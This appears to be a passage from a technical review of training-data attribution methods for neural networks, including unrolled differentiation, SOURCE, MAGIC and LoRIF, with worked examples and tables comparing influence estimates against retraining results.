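Those certificates rely on an exact formula for the optimum of a linear regression. Neural networks have no such formula, and their training often stops before it reaches a minimum. But if the initialization and batch order are fixed, each optimizer step computes the next parameters from the current ones and the example weights. The final model is then a function of the example weights. Unrolling differentiates that function through every step. It needs no inverse Hessian and does not assume that the gradients cancel at the end of training.

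### Two steps of gradient descent

Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 again, with weight w on the 10. The loss is the average of half the squared distances, and training consists of two gradient steps from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.25. The gradient is [(3 + w)θ − (6 + 10w)]/4, so the parameter after each step is

θ₁ = (6 + 10w)/16

θ₂ = (6 + 10w)(29 − w)/256.

With the 10 at full weight, θ is 1 after the first step and 1.75 after the second. Without the 10, θ is 0.375 and then 0.68, so removing it changes the final value by −1.07. The slope of θ₂ at w = 1 is 264/256, which gives an estimate of −1.03 for that change.

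A network has no formula like this for its final parameters, but the derivative can be updated along with them. Let r be the rate at which the current parameters change as weight comes off example z. It starts at zero, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues give the rule for each step of stochastic gradient descent:

new r = (I − ηH)r + (η/B) c∇L(z, θ).

Here η is the learning rate, H is the Hessian of the current batch, B is the batch size, and c is 1 if z is in the batch and 0 if not. In the example, every batch contains all four numbers and H is 1. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is −10 at the first step, so r becomes −10/16 = −0.625. The second step multiplies r by three quarters and adds −9/16, giving −1.03.

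This forward calculation needs little memory but tracks the effect of only one training example. Working backwards from one target function gives the derivatives for all training examples at once, but requires the parameters from every step.

The ordinary influence formula, applied at θ = 1.75, gives −2.06, almost double the true effect, because it assumes that training has converged. The unrolled estimate is 96% of the true effect. But with many more steps, the unrolled estimate approaches −1.5 while the removal effect approaches −2, the same gap as for the fully fitted mean. Unrolling removes the errors caused by assuming an optimum, but it still extrapolates linearly from full weight to zero.

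### Averaging over stretches of training

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduce the cost with a method named SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradient and Hessian as constant on average within each one. A handful of saved checkpoints then replaces the full record of training. In a direction with curvature s, a segment of K steps contributes

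(1/n) · [(1 − e^(−ηKs))/s] · average gradient of z

to the estimated effect of deletion. Each later segment multiplies this by its own factor e^(−ηKs). Training therefore forgets early changes in steep directions and keeps them in flat ones.

For large s, the bracket is close to 1/s, as in the influence formula. For small s, it is close to ηK, so a flat direction cannot produce an enormous estimate. With a single segment, SOURCE behaves much like an influence function with damping 1/(ηK), which mimics early stopping and needs no tuning. In the two-step example, the average gradient is −9.5, SOURCE gives −0.93, and the exact derivative is −1.03. Most of the difference between the last two comes from approximating two large steps with an exponential.

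Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on regression, image and text classification, and language modeling, using models with up to 120 million parameters. The largest model they knew of to which exact unrolling had been applied had 300,000 parameters. They retrained models on random halves of the data to compare several methods by linear datamodeling score (LDS). With checkpoints from one training run, SOURCE scored higher than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities across checkpoints.

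They also stopped some networks after three epochs of training on data with deliberately corrupted labels. SOURCE did best there, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, which fits the non-convergence gap described earlier. SOURCE also did well when training had two stages with different data and the deletion affected only the first. The influence formula cannot represent a deletion from only one stage.

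SOURCE estimates the average effect over possible batch orders, not the effect on a single run. Its estimate can therefore differ from retraining results because of its averaging, the linear extrapolation, or randomness in the retrained models.

### The exact derivative of one run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes two of those causes. It fixes the initialization, the batch order and every other random choice, so that each set of example weights produces exactly one model. It then computes the derivative of that model's output with respect to those weights, exactly apart from rounding. Its REPLAY algorithm works backwards through training, reconstructing earlier states as needed instead of storing them all, and adds up each example's contributions from every step where the example appeared.

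The predicted effect of a deletion is still the derivative times the change in weight. Retraining repeats the same random choices, so almost all of the remaining error comes from treating a finite deletion as an infinitesimal change.

They removed random subsets of the training data, retrained, and measured the loss on individual test examples. With 1% of the data removed, the LDS was:

| Model | Training | MAGIC | Earlier methods |
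|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | CIFAR-10 images | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B | Fine-tuning on instructions | 0.97 | No better than chance |

Predictions for a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text also scored close to 1 for small deletions. Scores fell as larger fractions of the data, such as 20%, were removed. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute the decline to curvature in the relationship between example weights and model output, which a linear approximation does not capture.

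On randomly chosen test examples, MAGIC's predicted losses also almost matched the true ones, while those of TRAK and of EK-FAC, a common approximation of the influence function, had the wrong order of magnitude. So linear extrapolation can be very accurate even in a neural network when a random 1% of the training examples is removed (500 images for CIFAR-10). Much of the poor agreement in earlier network experiments must then have had causes other than linear extrapolation.

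Random subsets are an easy test, though. Ilyas and Engstrom did not remove groups of similar examples, and a sum of derivatives is more likely to miss the combined effect of such a group. The LDS compares only ranks, so the decline at 20% means that the linearization error varies from subset to subset.

The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly, and many standard procedures are not. For the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside a square root in the Adam optimizer to keep the derivative from growing too large. They also suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the initialization, but the derivative then leaves out the data used in those steps.

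Each target function needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Since differentiation is linear, one pass can also differentiate a weighted combination of test losses. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, compute the derivatives of a few well-chosen combinations and use them to approximate the derivatives for many test examples. This reduces the compute MAGIC needs, but its group estimates are still additive.

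### Why long runs are harder

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested derivatives on an even smaller intervention. They left one example out of one batch, kept the rest of the run the same, and measured the change in validation loss. Earlier formulas assumed plain stochastic gradient descent, although most modern models use AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. These are some of the Spearman correlations with retraining, for models trained with AdamW:

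| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| MLP, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimizer helps in every row, but the error is still large at high learning rates. Deng and colleagues attribute most of it to the linear approximation. Each step adds error in proportion to the learning rate, and that error carries through later steps. The correlations were therefore nearly perfect for examples used close to the end of training and worse for those used early. The efficient SGD formula they extended also approximates each Hessian by products of gradients, which may add to the error.

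Their correlations are well below MAGIC's, although both tests hold the randomness fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom chose smooth training procedures and removed hundreds of examples at once, whereas leaving one example out of one step can have a tiny effect.

In a long training run, the derivative may not be computable. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and used MAGIC to score each block of 512 tokens. In a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as the calculation moved backwards through training. Growth of 0.4% over all 30,518 steps would multiply the derivative by about 10⁵³. The numbers overflowed, and 44.7% of the blocks had no finite score.

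Limiting the size of the derivative at each step made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. With 12 retrained subsets per seed, neither differs clearly from zero.

Scores were much higher over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, trained for 100 more steps from each, and computed the derivative over those steps alone. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. A 400-step window in the smaller model scored −0.08, but it also used smaller batches, so the low score may not be due to the window's length alone.

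Scores that are accurate for a short window can be poor predictors of what happens when a whole category of data is removed for longer. Worked arithmetic examples were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and their average score was close to zero. Yet when Lee and colleagues removed them for eight epochs, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after removing the same number of random blocks. Linearization is only one possible reason for the mismatch, because the removal lasted much longer than the scored windows and the test measured accuracy rather than loss.

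### When randomness hides a deletion

With the randomness fixed, we learn how an example affects one particular model. But people often want to know what would happen if they trained a new model without the example, and that depends on the new initialization and batch order.

The effect of one example usually shrinks as the dataset grows, but the variation between runs may not. Suppose a test loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and deleting one example raises the average loss by 0.001. If the runs are independent, reducing the standard error of the difference to the size of the effect takes 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. Using the same seeds for both sets reduces the number of runs needed, provided that paired runs stay similar.

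This helps to explain why every method that SOURCE's developers tested, including SOURCE, scored much worse when they removed a single example than when they removed a large subset. The score can also depend on the seed. In *Bayesian Influence Functions*, two estimators had similar LDS values on each seed, but the values varied substantially between seeds. Lee and colleagues ranked the same blocks using runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and found correlations of only −0.01 to 0.09 between the rankings, although the kinds of data with extreme scores stayed the same.

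Mlodozeniec and colleagues respond by changing the target. They treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset, and define an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. There are several ways to measure the change:

- the shift in the average output
- the increase in the variance of the output
- the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other

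Removing an example can affect the average and the variance of a model's predictions across training runs differently. For instance, if a model predicts 0.5 in every run with the example, but 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half without it, removal leaves the average unchanged but raises the variance from 0 to 0.25. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case in a small regression task, where removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions much more variable. They also predicted that removing certain MNIST images would change the variance a lot but the average little, and confirmed this by retraining.

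Researchers can estimate the new distribution without retraining on the reduced data. They train several models on the full data, compute the unrolled derivative for each, and use it to shift that model's output. On a dataset of concrete strengths, the predicted distribution was closer to the results of actual retraining than the original distribution was. This approach accounts for randomness in training, but each shift is still a linear extrapolation, so the error from treating a deletion as a small change in weight remains.

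### Fifty deletions and fifty seeds

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, measured the effects of single deletions directly by averaging over seeds. LoRIF compresses stored gradients so that influence estimates work for very large language models. They validated it in a much smaller setting, with GPT2-small and 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text. They chose 50 sequences at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one of the chosen sequences, 2,550 runs in total.

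Runs with the same seed had the same initialization and batches. Removing a sequence reduced its batch from eight sequences to seven and left the others alone, which kept the paired runs as similar as possible. Li and colleagues then averaged the changes in loss over the 50 seeds for each of 487 validation passages, and averaged the influence scores over the 50 full-data models in the same way. These are the Spearman correlations across the 50 deletions, averaged over the passages:

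| Estimator | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |
| LoGRA, an earlier compression method | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |

Influence estimates from the end of training are therefore informative about the average effect of a single deletion but rank the deletions only roughly. Compressed gradients, an approximate Hessian, incomplete training, leftover noise and linearization could all contribute to the errors in these estimates, and the experiment does not separate them. The intervals account for the choice of validation passages but not for the choice of deleted sequences or seeds, so they understate the uncertainty. Removing one sequence from 1,024 is a much larger change than removing one from a normal training set.

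A second experiment removed the highest- or lowest-scoring sequences from the full set of 232,585. For each of ten validation passages, Li and colleagues retrained with three seeds and measured perplexity on that passage, which rises as the model predicts the text less well. These are the average changes with LoRIF's scores:

| Sequences removed | Most helpful removed | Most harmful removed |
|---|---|---|
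| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

The changes had the predicted sign at every size. But smaller datasets also meant fewer training steps, and Li and colleagues did not compare the changes with predicted amounts. The experiment supports using the scores to choose which data to remove, but does not show that the scores estimate the size of the effect.

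### Removing every sentence with a given property

Sindlinger and colleagues instead used retraining to test whether models needed sentences with a given property to handle that property correctly. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, both with those sentences and after removing every one they could find. When a model did need the sentences, the researchers checked whether influence functions ranked them highly.

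Four of the properties were grammatical, such as reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself") and words like "anymore" that normally need a negation. The others were facts that link two entities, such as a country and its capital. For the two largest training sets, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy to around chance or below for three of the four grammatical properties. Accuracy on the facts depended much less on the removed sentences. For facts with enough support in the training data, it fell by 3.7 percentage points, from 18.8%, and by 3.2 points for a model trained on Wikipedia.

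To score a training sentence, they subtracted its influence on an incorrect test sentence from its influence on the correct version. These are the highest shares of the top ten sentences that had the property, among three influence methods on the models trained on the most data:

| Property | Share with the property |
|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("there are few cars") | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words like "anymore" | Up to 51% |
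| Reflexive pronouns | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

Keyword search found sentences with reflexive pronouns 100% of the time and matched the best influence method on word order in questions, but did worse on the rest.

A low share does not necessarily mean that the influence estimates are wrong. Many of the other high-ranking sentences were related to the property. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun but could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top sentences for one method mentioned only one of the two entities. Removing such sentences might have an effect, but retraining without the chosen set does not test that.

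A high share also doesn't show that the estimated removal effects are accurate. Retraining tested the removal of the whole set, whereas each influence score concerned a single sentence. If thousands of sentences teach the same rule, removing one may change almost nothing. Sindlinger and colleagues also rescaled every gradient to the same length, which discards information about the size of an effect, and scored only a sample of the corpus. They used one seed and trained the models with and without the property on data in different orders, so some of the change in accuracy could be random.

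Removing the high-ranking sentences themselves would be a more direct test. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Dai and colleagues did this in 2026 for 15 grammatical phenomena, using much less training text. When they removed the most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon, accuracy fell more than when they removed as many random sentences.
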